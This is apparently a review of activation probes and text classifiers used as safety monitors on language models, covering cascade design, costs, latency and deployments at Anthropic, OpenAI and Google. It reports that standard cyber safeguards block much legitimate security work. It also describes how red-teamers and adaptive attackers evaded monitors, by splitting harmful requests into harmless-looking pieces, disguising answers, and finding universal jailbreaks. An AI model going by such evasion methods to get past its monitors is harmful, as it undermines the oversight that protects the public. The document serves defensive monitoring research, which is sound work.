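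The best combination of the selected probe and Flash had a lower weighted error than either alone, and called Flash on fewer than 10% of prompts. The paper gives the share as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. Combining the probe with Flash also worked better than combining it with Pro at every level of spending, even though the cost estimates favoured Pro.

The cascade's advantage is uncertain. Most of the 95% confidence intervals overlap, mainly because another 100 training runs could have produced a noticeably better or worse probe. To plot the results, the researchers also tried many thresholds on the test prompts themselves, which probably makes the cascade look slightly better than it would in use.

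The cascade may handle rewrites poorly despite its low average error. Flash recognised many narrative rewrites that the probe missed, but it can only help with those that the probe scores above τ₁. Kramár and colleagues report the cascade's overall error but not its miss rate for rewrites, so it is unclear how many rewrites reach Flash.

### Attackers who adapt

Kramár and colleagues conclude that these improvements do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, in which people change their prompts in response to the defence. They cite other work arguing that a significant reduction may be impossible. Attackers with access to a model's internals can also defeat probes.

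The researchers gave an attacking model up to ten turns and told it after each one whether it had got past the monitor and drawn a harmful answer. The model succeeded no more often than it would have by repeating its opening attempt independently. A monitor that judges every prompt separately gives a persistent user many chances, so an operator also has reason to look for repeated attempts from the same account. The researchers prefer cascades with fixed thresholds to ones that choose between thresholds at random, because a random choice would help someone who sends the same prompt again.

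## Deployed systems: red-teaming and live traffic

*Constitutional Classifiers++* probably provides the best evidence of how a probe works in deployment. Anthropic paid people to attack a safeguard built around a probe, then ran the safeguard on a month of real traffic. Attackers rarely got past the whole system, and it flagged very few requests in ordinary use. But this probe reads every layer and continues to run while the model answers, so the results are only weak evidence for a probe that reads only early layers or classifies the request before generation.

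OpenAI uses probes to decide whether a message concerns biology or cybersecurity, a task closer to subject detection. However, its recall figures cover the whole safeguard, not just the probes.

### Why one classifier replaced two

Anthropic's earlier safeguard against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons used separate classifiers for prompts and outputs, and the output classifier could not see the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues found two kinds of attack that exploited this separation. In one, the attacker splits a request into harmless-looking pieces and has the model put them together. In the other, the attacker has the model disguise its answer, sometimes so that it makes sense only to someone who has seen the prompt.

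Such attacks also make the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74% of graduate-level science questions correctly, but only 32% under one attack and 49% under another. The gap between the two attacks concerned the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

The researchers replaced the prompt classifier with an exchange classifier and dropped the output classifier. The exchange classifier first checks the prompt alone. Then, as the model writes its answer, the classifier checks the answer in batches of tokens, together with the prompt. The researchers used a classifier trained on prompts and ran it on whole exchanges without special training.

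The splitting attack is a problem for any monitor that runs before generation, including one that only looks for a subject. A request split into pieces may contain no recognisable mention of a pathogen, and the model may not represent the pathogen until it starts to reassemble the request. Cunningham and colleagues found that these attacks often became detectable once the model began responding.

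### What the red-teamers found

Anthropic gave red-teamers eight questions about such weapons and offered up to $35,000 for a single attack method that worked on all of them. A language model graded each answer against a checklist. An answer counted as harmful if it met at least half as many checklist points as an answer from a model without safeguards. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it succeeded on more than five of the eight questions.

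Red-teamers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities over 695,000 queries to the old design, and 2 over 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions, and the red-teamers estimated that these took an average of 27 hours to find. Only one attack on the exchange classifier worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours.

The rate of vulnerabilities per query fell by about half, but the counts are small. If the two designs were equally easy to break, chance would give the exchange classifier two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities about a quarter of the time. The two designs also guarded different models, although the researchers doubt that this mattered much. The longer search time is some further evidence that the exchange classifier is harder to break.

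The exchange classifier also used about 50% more computation than the old design. The researchers first reduced this with a cascade of two text classifiers. The smaller one screened all traffic and passed about 10% of it to the larger one. They then replaced the smaller classifier with a probe.

### Training a probe to judge an unfinished answer

A probe that runs while the model is answering has to score unfinished text, but its training labels apply to whole exchanges. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless chemistry discussion, and only one goes on to discuss a weapon. Ordinary training labels the shared opening harmful in one exchange and harmless in the other, which pushes the probe's score for that harmless opening towards 0.5.

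Cunningham and colleagues avoided this by changing how much each part of an exchange counts in training:

1. For each token, join the activations from every layer into one long list h_t and compute z_t = w·h_t + b.
2. Average the latest 16 of these values to get a window score z̄_t.
3. Compare σ(z̄_t) with the label for the whole exchange and compute the usual penalty for each window.
4. Multiply each penalty by the weight exp(z̄_t) / Σ exp(z̄), where the sum covers all windows in the exchange.
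5. Add up the weighted penalties and adjust w and b to reduce the total.

Because of the fourth step, the softmax weighting, windows that the probe scores as harmless barely count.

Take an exchange with only four windows, where the first three score −3 and the last scores 4. These are the total penalties under each label:

| Label of the exchange | All windows weighted equally | Softmax weighting |
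|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.29 | 0.03 |
| Harmless | 1.04 | 4.01 |

If the exchange is harmful, the probe's low score for the opening and high score for the last window are both correct. Equal weighting still gives it a large penalty for the opening, while softmax weighting gives it almost none. If the exchange is harmless, the high score for the last window is a false alarm, and the penalty is about four times as large under softmax weighting as under equal weighting. This suits a live monitor, because a single false alarm is enough to cut off an answer.

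The softmax weighting and the 16-token average each improved the probe on their own, and the two together worked best. Windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens did worse. In deployment, a moving average replaces the window, so the system stores only one number between tokens.

The researchers trained the probe on about a quarter of the data they had for the text classifiers, and more data did not help. With each detector's threshold set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, the probe missed fewer recorded attacks than the smaller text classifier and nearly matched the larger one, which Anthropic had fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests.

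### Adding the classifier's score to the probe's

In the finished system, the probe scores every exchange. If its score passes a threshold, a text classifier fine-tuned from Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange too, and the system combines the two:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

Both scores are the raw values before the sigmoid. Suppose the probe escalates anything above 0 and the system refuses anything with a combined score above 1. (These thresholds are invented for the example.)

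| Exchange | Probe | Classifier | Combined | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless question about virus research | 3 | −2 | 0.75 | Allowed |
| Disguised weapons request | 3 | 2 | 2.55 | Refused |
| Weapons request with a weak probe score | 0.5 | 4 | 2.08 | Refused |
| Weapons request that the probe misses | −1 | Not run | None | Allowed |

In the first row, the classifier corrects the probe's false alarm. In the third, its score makes up for the probe's weak one. In the last row, the exchange never reaches the classifier. A classifier score of 5 would have brought the combined score to 1.7.

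After the first detector escalates a case, Anthropic keeps its score, which an ordinary cascade would discard, because the two detectors together did better than either alone on recorded attacks. The probe's scores were also less correlated with the larger text classifier's scores than the smaller text classifier's scores were.

A simplified calculation illustrates why this matters. Suppose two equally good detectors have random errors with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of ρ. The error of their average then has a variance of

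(1 + ρ) / 2

If the errors are identical, ρ is 1 and averaging doesn't help. If attacks score 4 points higher than harmless text on average and the errors follow a bell curve, one detector alone misses about 18% of attacks at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Averaging two detectors reduces this to about 16% if ρ is 0.9, but to about 6% if ρ is 0.5. A second detector therefore helps much more if its mistakes differ from the first one's.

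The size of the improvement in Anthropic's test is somewhat uncertain because the researchers chose each pair's weights on the same attacks they used to measure its performance, which inflates every pair's result. But equal weights did nearly as well when combining the probe with the larger classifier, so this probably made little difference.

It is also unclear why the probe and the external classifier make different errors. Anthropic writes in its announcement that the probe "appears to see things the external classifier can't". The activations may contain information that the text classifier can't compute from the text. But the probe also uses a larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, and is trained differently, and either of these could produce different errors. A fair test would compare the probe with a text classifier fine-tuned from the same model.

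Anthropic also writes that probes are harder to fool, because an attacker can manipulate a model's output more easily than its internal representations. Its 2025 study of bioweapons probes raised the opposite concern, that a probe might be more exposed because it sits inside the model under attack. The later red-teaming doesn't settle which is right, because the attackers faced the probe and the text classifier together.

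### One vulnerability in 198,000 attempts

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the finished system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no attack that worked on all eight questions. These are the results for all four designs, with the share of live traffic each one refused:

| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Vulnerabilities per million queries | Traffic refused |
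|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt classifier and output classifier | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and text classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The last design has the lowest rate of vulnerabilities, but one more discovery would have doubled it. If it were just as easy to break as the cascade of text classifiers, it would still account for at most one of the two designs' six vulnerabilities about half the time. In the same comparison with the original design, the chance is about one in seven. The probe system is therefore fairly likely to be more robust than the original design, but its lead over the text-only cascade could easily be luck. The probe clearly achieved similar robustness with far less computation (about 40 times less than the single exchange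 classifier).

The absence of a universal attack is also weaker evidence than it seems. Red-teamers in the bounty programme didn't find one for the text-only cascade either, but experts outside it did, with considerable effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues also found that faults in the surrounding software can let attacks through even when the classifiers work, so a good probe doesn't guarantee a safe system.

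### What a month of traffic can and cannot show

From December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, the researchers ran the system on real requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a shadow deployment, which means that it scored traffic without acting on the result. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system would have refused 0.05%. (The paper calls this probe the "first-layer probe", meaning the first stage of the cascade and not the first layer of the model.)

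Out of a million requests, the text classifier would check about 55,000 and the system would refuse about 500. Anthropic's announcement gives 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries, but in the paper it is the share of all queries that were refused. Some of the refused queries may have been real attempts to get weapons information. Since such attempts are very rare, 0.05% is roughly an upper limit on the false positive rate.

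Anthropic compares this rate with the 0.38% it reported for the first version of its classifiers in 2025, a drop of 87%. The original design in the table is Anthropic's newer implementation of that approach. It refused only 0.073%, so the drop from that design is about a third. The probe system refused slightly more than the two designs before it. These rates come from different periods, so small differences may not mean much.

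The miss rate can't be measured from live traffic. The other 945,000 requests got low probe scores, and no one knows how many of them sought help with a weapon, because these statistics don't distinguish missed attacks from harmless requests. A low refusal rate doesn't show that the probe catches attacks, since a detector that never flagged anything would have an even lower one.

An operator could have people or a stronger model check a random sample of the unflagged requests, but misses may be too rare to appear in it. If one unflagged request in 100,000 were harmful, a sample of 10,000 would contain none about 90% of the time. Red-teaming provides some evidence about misses, but only for attacks red-teamers think of. A shadow deployment blocks nobody, so it can't show how real users would change their requests after a refusal.

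The published results also don't report how many attacks the probe caught from the prompt alone, so they don't show how well it would do before generation. Anthropic also trained it to detect harmful exchanges, whereas a subject monitor would need to recognise weapons as a subject.

### OpenAI's subject filter

The first tier of OpenAI's safeguard is a topical classifier that selects which messages go to the safety reasoner. Cunningham and colleagues note that the GPT-5 version checked for content related to biology.

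The first tier was originally a separate classifier model, and OpenAI added probes to it in July 2026. For the two larger GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI now runs both an activation-based topical classifier and an updated version of the separate classifier. If either flags a message, the message goes to the safety reasoner. The smallest model, Luna, has only a separate classifier.

Flagging a message when either classifier flags it reduces misses but increases false alarms. If each classifier misses 10% of biology messages, the pair misses only 1% when their errors are independent, but still 10% when both miss the same messages. If each wrongly flags 5% of other messages, the pair wrongly flags between 5 and 10%. This tradeoff is sensible in the first tier of a cascade. Anthropic's weighted score suits the final decision better, since a confident classifier score can outweigh a mistaken probe score.

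OpenAI tested the two tiers together on deliberately difficult examples that experts had checked. The system card gives these recall figures:

| Subject | Overall | Prompt | Generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 94.8% | 87.7% | 89.7% |
| Cybersecurity | 80.6% | 74.9% | 79.8% |

The overall figure is higher than the other two in both rows, so it probably counts an example as caught if the system flagged either the prompt or the answer. If so, checking the prompt as well as the answer added about five points in biology but less than one in cybersecurity, where the answer check caught nearly every case that the prompt check did. Checking the prompt could still be worthwhile because it can stop an answer earlier.

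These figures measure detection of high-risk content, not of subject matter. The safety reasoner reads only what the first tier passes on, so the first tier must have flagged at least 94.8% of the biology examples and 80.6% of the cyber examples. Its recall could be much higher, because the reasoner may have caused most of the misses. There is no way to tell how much the probes contributed, and the card gives no false positive rate with these figures.

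OpenAI's other use of probes is to pause answers that may be turning harmful in higher-risk cases. This is closer to Anthropic's use, except that OpenAI does not describe adding the probe's score to the final verdict. OpenAI does not say how the probes in either use pool tokens or which layers they read, so they may or may not be early-layer probes.

### Outside tests of OpenAI's safeguards

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing up to launch, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix those attacks, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

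This doesn't show that OpenAI's safeguards are weaker than Anthropic's, because the tests differed. During its tests, the institute could see the exact policy wording, the safety reasoner's thinking and the classifiers' labels, which ordinary attackers cannot. It also succeeded in cybersecurity, where harmful and legitimate requests are particularly similar, while Anthropic's red-teamers asked about weapons.

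OpenAI's own automated search found an attack that initially completed 10% of the tasks on a hacking benchmark with safeguards on, compared with 83% when they were set not to block. After OpenAI improved the safeguards, the same attack completed none. This is good evidence that the safeguards now stop this attack, but not that they would stop a new one.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, which used both harmful and harmless requests. With its safeguards on, GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also answered fewer of the harmless requests, 95.3% compared with 99%. These figures include refusals by the model itself. OpenAI had trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse more reliably and kept the same general design of activation classifiers, so better training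 probably explains much of the improvement.

OpenAI's safeguards on cyber requests depend heavily on who is asking. Under standard access, GPT-6 Astra completed 2.4% of a set of tasks that asked for proof-of-concept exploits. Under Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's access programme for vetted defenders, it completed 92%. Most of these tasks were presumably legitimate, since OpenAI uses them to measure how well the model serves defenders. The standard safeguards, including the model's own refusals, therefore block a lot of useful security work, and OpenAI relies on vetting to restore it.

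### Current models

OpenAI kept both uses of probes for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It trains the probes separately for each model because activation patterns differ between models.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows that OpenAI still had separate biology classifiers around its newer model, which it released in November. SecureBio asked versions with and without these classifiers for help evading screening. An early version without them rarely refused, but every version with full safeguards refused every request, so the classifiers probably made up for a lapse in the model's own training. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the classifiers. The report's summary calls them system-level classifiers, which could mean text classifiers, probes or both.

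Anthropic restricts its newer models partly by subject. Its *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of one model. Fable, the version for general use, has additional safeguards that prevent it from performing certain tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity.

In its August account of the safeguards on the earlier Fable 5, Anthropic describes the biology classifiers as "smaller, automated AI systems" that detect both requests for restricted biology tasks and harmful output. Flagged requests go to a less capable model, Opus 5, so a user whose request is wrongly flagged still gets an answer, though a somewhat worse one. This makes a classifier that reacts to the subject matter easier to tolerate. Anthropic's description fits separate text classifiers better than probes, but it doesn't rule out a probe that screens traffic first, as in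 the system Anthropic tested on Sonnet 4.5.

Google's January 2026 study reported that its work had informed probes deployed in Gemini, but it predates Gemini 4 and so doesn't show whether the current model uses them. Anthropic's accounts of Fable 5 and 5.1 likewise don't show which safeguards Fable 5.2 uses. The clearest current evidence of a probe used as a subject filter is therefore OpenAI's first tier, where the probe runs alongside an older classifier and never makes the final decision.

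## What probes and text classifiers cost to run

The cascades that Anthropic and Google tested put a probe first mainly to save computation. On its own, a probe on the monitored model needs thousands to millions of times fewer operations than a text classifier. The reduction for a whole cascade is much smaller, between about twofold and a hundredfold in published tests, because the second classifier accounts for nearly all of the computation. Reading a shallow layer saves almost nothing if the monitored model runs anyway, but it can more than halve the computation a sidecar model needs.

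### Operations per token

A linear probe's weighted sum takes one multiplication and one addition per number, so a probe that reads L layers of width d (the length of each activation) needs about

2Ld

operations per token. A text classifier is usually a language model, which uses most of its N parameters once per token, in one multiplication and one addition. It needs about

2N

operations per token. This leaves out the work of relating each token to the others, which grows with the length of the text. By the estimates of McKenzie and colleagues, that work adds only about 7% for Llama 3.1 8B on a text of 4,000 tokens. At the 900,000 tokens of Google's long prompts, the same formula gives about 15 times the basic cost. A linear probe's cost per token stays the same at any length.

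Cunningham and colleagues compare a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B with a text classifier built from Gemma 3 4B. Their estimate uses 46 layers of width 4,096 for the larger model, so the probe needs 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000 operations per token. The classifier needs 2 × 4 billion, or 8 billion. But Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers of width 5,376, so the probe needs about 667,000 operations. With this correction, the classifier needs about 12,000 times as many operations as the probe instead of about 21,000 times, which hardly affects the argument.

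A probe on one of those layers needs 10,752 operations. The monitored model needs about 54 billion per token, so even the all-layer probe adds about 0.001% to the model's computation.

### What the published figures compare

The published savings range from tenfold to a millionfold, largely because they measure different things:

| Study | Figure | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues, bioweapons prompts | 0.1% for a probe, 0.6 to 25% for text classifiers | Added computation as a share of the monitored model's |
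| Cunningham and colleagues, production system | 40-fold | A probe backed by a text classifier, against an older text classifier on all traffic |
| McKenzie and colleagues | About 1,000,000-fold | Operations of a probe, against those of a language model |
| Kramár and colleagues | Over 10,000-fold | Cost of a probe, against that of a prompted Gemini model |
| Goodfire, for Rakuten | 10- to 500-fold | Cost of a sidecar model with a probe, against that of prompting a larger model |
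| Popovič and Färber | 1% slowdown against 43.64% | Writing speed while a probe or a text classifier labels names |

Anthropic's 0.1% figure is only illustrative because the company keeps the details of its models confidential. A linear probe should need far less compute than that. The same study uses an assumed overhead of 3% for the suffix probe's added question, but the actual overhead depends on the length of the prompt. A 30-token question adds 3% to a 1,000-token prompt but 30% to a 100-token prompt.

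The millionfold figure depends on the choice of text classifier. McKenzie and colleagues count 16,384 operations per token for their attention probe. An 8-billion-parameter model needs about a million times as many, and a 1-billion-parameter model needs about 120,000 times as many.

Rakuten saves much less because it has to run a sidecar model to get activations. Prompting GPT-5 Mini cost about 10 times as much as the probe, and prompting Claude Opus 4.1 cost about 500 times as much. The comparison leaves out the probe's strongest competitor, the fine-tuned DeBERTa classifier, which is smaller than the sidecar model and presumably costs less to run.

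### The cost of a cascade

Cunningham and colleagues calculate the cost of a cascade as

C = c₁ + f × c₂

where c₁ is the cost of the first stage, c₂ is the cost of the second, and f is the share of harmless prompts that the first stage escalates (harmful ones are too rare to matter). With their figures of 0.1% for a probe and 25% for a large text classifier, the costs as a share of the monitored model's computation are:

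| Prompts escalated | First stage | Second stage | Total | Second stage's share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.25% | 0.35% | 71% |
| 5.5% | 0.1% | 1.38% | 1.48% | 93% |
| 20% | 0.1% | 5% | 5.1% | 98% |

Running the text classifier on every prompt would cost 25%. If a probe escalates 20% of prompts to the classifier, the total is 5.1%. Making the probe free would lower that only to 5%, while halving the number of prompts it escalates would lower it to 2.6%. An operator should therefore be willing to pay for a more elaborate probe if it raises fewer false alarms.

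The formula fits Anthropic's production figures. In the company's cascade of two text classifiers, the first used about a third as much compute as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. If the second uses 1 unit of compute per input, the cascade averages 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units. The first stage accounts for 77% of that, which matches the share Cunningham and colleagues report. Replacing the first stage with a probe that uses almost no compute and escalates 5.5% of traffic lowers the average to 0.055 units, a roughly eightfold reduction that also matches their figure.

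The 40-fold reduction is measured against a less favourable baseline, an older exchange classifier that read all traffic. The researchers report that a newer text classifier and more efficient software alone cut the cost about threefold, so the probe accounts for only part of the reduction. The finished system used 3.5% as much computation as Anthropic's reimplementation of its original design. The first version of that design added 23% to the cost of running the model. If the reimplementation added about as much, the finished system adds roughly 0.8%.

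The same researchers reduced the cost 100-fold on recorded exchanges, compared with running the second classifier on every exchange. By the formula, that requires an escalation rate of about 1%. The 5.5% rate on live traffic limits the reduction to about 18-fold.

Kramár and colleagues estimate that their best cascade cost about one-fiftieth as much as Gemini 2.5 Flash alone. This implies that it escalated about 2% of cases, closer to the lower of the two rates they report. The cascade built by McKenzie and colleagues cut the cost only 2.5-fold, even though its probe alone is about a million times cheaper than the fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B it was paired with, because it had to send 40% of cases to that model to match its accuracy.

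A subject monitor must also escalate at least the subject's share of traffic to catch every prompt about it. If 10% of prompts concern cybersecurity, even a perfect subject probe sends 10% of prompts to the second stage. Monitoring a rare subject, such as dangerous pathogens, should therefore cost much less than monitoring a common one.

### When a shallow layer saves computation

If the monitored model runs anyway, a linear probe adds as many operations at layer 8 as at layer 24, because the layers have the same width. Stopping the model early saves computation only on requests that the operator blocks.

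Suppose a 32-layer model with 8 billion parameters receives a million prompts of 1,000 tokens each. The model needs about 16 trillion operations to process each prompt. If a probe at layer 8 blocks one prompt in 1,000 and the model stops there, the operator saves three-quarters of the processing on 1,000 prompts, or 0.075% of all prompt processing. Blocking those prompts also avoids the computation needed to answer them, but a probe at the last layer would avoid that too.

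A cascade saves even less this way, since most flagged prompts are harmless and must still pass through the remaining layers. Speed is a better reason to read a shallow layer. If the model takes 200 milliseconds to process a prompt, a probe at layer 8 can produce a score after about 50, so the second classifier could start 150 milliseconds sooner.

The calculation is different for a sidecar model, because the operator can delete every layer above the one the probe reads. Goodfire's probes for Rakuten read layer 12 of the 32 layers in Llama 3.1 8B. The full model needs about 16 billion operations per token, and the first 12 layers need three-eighths of that, about 6 billion. Deleting the other layers therefore cuts computation by 62.5% on every prompt, whether or not the probe flags it. Jiao and Anderson similarly expect a 39% reduction if they remove the layers above their best one, layer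 22 of 36.

A shortened sidecar model still needs much more computation than a probe on the monitored model. A complete text classifier with 3 billion parameters needs six billion operations per token. The shortened sidecar adds about 4% to the computation of a monitored model with 70 billion parameters.

The Rakuten design also needs computation for its sparse autoencoder, which turns 4,096 numbers into 32,768 features. This takes about 268 million operations per token, or 4% of the shortened sidecar's work. Goodfire also tested the probes on 128-token pieces that overlap by 32 tokens, so the sidecar processes about a third more tokens than a long message contains.

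Once the sidecar is running, extra probes add very little compute. A thousand linear probes on the same activation would need about 8 million operations per token, a little over 0.1% of the sidecar's compute.

### How long users wait

Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, calculate the total delay with separate prompt and output classifiers as

T = T_prompt + T_model + T_output + 2T_network

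If two classifiers take 50 milliseconds each, the model takes 300, and two network steps take 10 each, the user waits 420 milliseconds. A probe runs within the model's own process, so the wait stays at about 300. In the reported experiments, the probe took less than 1 millisecond, while generation typically took 50 to 500. The delays cited for guard models range from 4 to 1,430 milliseconds per turn.

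This formula overstates the delay from prompt classifiers because it treats the model as waiting for the classifier to finish. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a small classifier can read the prompt while the monitored model processes it. If the classifier finishes first, the user waits no longer than they would without it. A suffix probe does delay the answer, since the monitored model has to process the appended question.

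Probes have a clearer advantage over output classifiers. A separate classifier has to process each new piece of text after the model writes it, while a probe can score the activations as the model computes them.

Popovič and Färber measured how much name detection slows GPT-2 XL, which took 28.1 milliseconds to generate a token. Their probes added 0.27 milliseconds per token. XLM-RoBERTa, a text classifier with 559 million parameters, added 21.8 milliseconds and slowed generation by 43.64%, partly because it reread the text after every token. Running it once every 20 tokens would add about 1.1 milliseconds per token and slow generation by roughly 4%. The 43.64% slowdown is a poor guide to how long it takes to check a prompt, which the classifier has to read only once.

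Some text classifiers are also slow because they generate their answers token by token. Jiao and Anderson compared three detectors of about 4 billion parameters on the same agent records. Their detector, which runs its own copy of a model and reads the activations, took 40 milliseconds. AgentDoG, which generates a two-token label, took 53, and Qwen3Guard, which generates about 13 tokens, took 215. A text classifier that outputs a single number, like those McKenzie and colleagues trained, would probably be about as fast as the activation-based detector.

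In a cascade, only the escalated prompts are delayed by the second stage. If that stage takes 100 milliseconds and 5.5% of prompts reach it, the average delay is 5.5 milliseconds, but about one prompt in 18 is delayed by the full 100.

### Getting activations out of serving software

The calculations for probes on the monitored model don't count any work to obtain its activations, but the software that runs the model may make them hard to use. To save time, programs such as vLLM, an open-source server for language models, record a sequence of graphics processor (GPU) operations as a CUDA graph and replay it for later requests. Python code attached to a layer to copy its activations doesn't run during a replay.

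*Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (2026) measured how much copying every layer's activations out of the GPU slows inference. With vLLM-Hook, users waited 10 to 15 times as long for the first token, even at one request per second. DMI-Lib, a library designed for this copying, added less than 10% to the time per token at up to 16 requests per second. *vLLM Hook v1* (2026) describes a version of vLLM-Hook that includes the copying in the recording by default. Much of the slowdown is therefore probably avoidable.

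Copying all the activations off the GPU also moves far more data than a probe needs. For a 1,000-token prompt, Qwen3-4B's activations take up about 184 megabytes (36 layers of width 2,560, at two bytes per number). A probe that runs on the GPU only has to send back a score.

Even small additions can slow a server considerably if engineers implement them badly. *Runtime Observability for Heterogeneous Attention Memory* (2026) describes measuring instruments, not classifiers, that ran continuously inside a server for Qwen2.5-7B. The first version cut tokens processed per second by 52.8%. Measuring in fewer places, and doing less work in each place, reduced the loss to 2.26%.

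The engineers also tried measuring only one call in 64. This didn't slow the server any further, but the instruments collected no data, because the Python code that chose when to measure ran only while the server was making the recording. A probe could fail in the same way and seem not to slow the server only because it isn't running, so operators should regularly send test prompts that the probe ought to flag.

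When many prompts begin with the same text, a server can cache the results for that text and skip most of the computation next time. A probe that pools over all tokens would then miss the cached ones unless the operator also stored the probe's earlier results. *Language Model Security Modules* (2026) therefore probes the prompt's last token, which vLLM always computes.

This need not take much storage. Kramár and colleagues show that even an attention probe can update its score one token at a time. For each head, it can keep two running totals:

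a_t = a_(t−1) + exp(q·y_t)(v·y_t)

b_t = b_(t−1) + exp(q·y_t)

The head's output is a_t / b_t, so the operator could store a_t and b_t for each head alongside the cached text. The compute needed to score a prompt then grows only linearly with its length.

### Training, upkeep and false alarms

Training a probe on short texts is inexpensive. McKenzie and colleagues paid less than $10 a month to store 414 gigabytes of datasets and activations, and training took at most two hours on one GPU. Their whole project, including failed experiments, cost about $7,000 in computing. Jiao and Anderson trained a probe in 0.36 hours, compared with 2.11 hours for fine-tuning the same model on the same data.

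Adding long prompts to the training data made probe training 22 times more expensive for Kramár and colleagues at Google, because the activations no longer fitted in their processors' memory. With a model as wide as Gemma 3 27B, one layer's activations for a million-token prompt would take up about 11 gigabytes, and all 62 layers' about 667 gigabytes. The Google researchers recommend storing activations on disk for single-layer probes, whereas Anthropic recomputes them during training for its all-layer probes.

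An operator also has to train new probes whenever the monitored model changes. This takes little computation, since collecting activations for 70,000 training prompts is about as much work as processing 70,000 prompts from users. Choosing new thresholds and repeating the red-teaming probably costs much more. A prompt classifier or a probe on a sidecar model can stay in place when the main model changes, because neither depends on its activations.

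Probes and text classifiers both need labelled examples for each new subject. McKenzie and colleagues note that choosing what to monitor and preparing data for each concept takes substantial effort, and that an operator may overlook something important. Data collected once a probe is in use can improve it. Adding just 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probe would run improved their results significantly.

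Reviewing false alarms may take more resources than running the probe. Anthropic's production system would refuse roughly 500 requests in a million, and a person spending five minutes on each would need about 42 hours to review them. An all-layer probe on Gemma 3 27B could score the same million requests with about as much computation as the model uses to process 12 of them.
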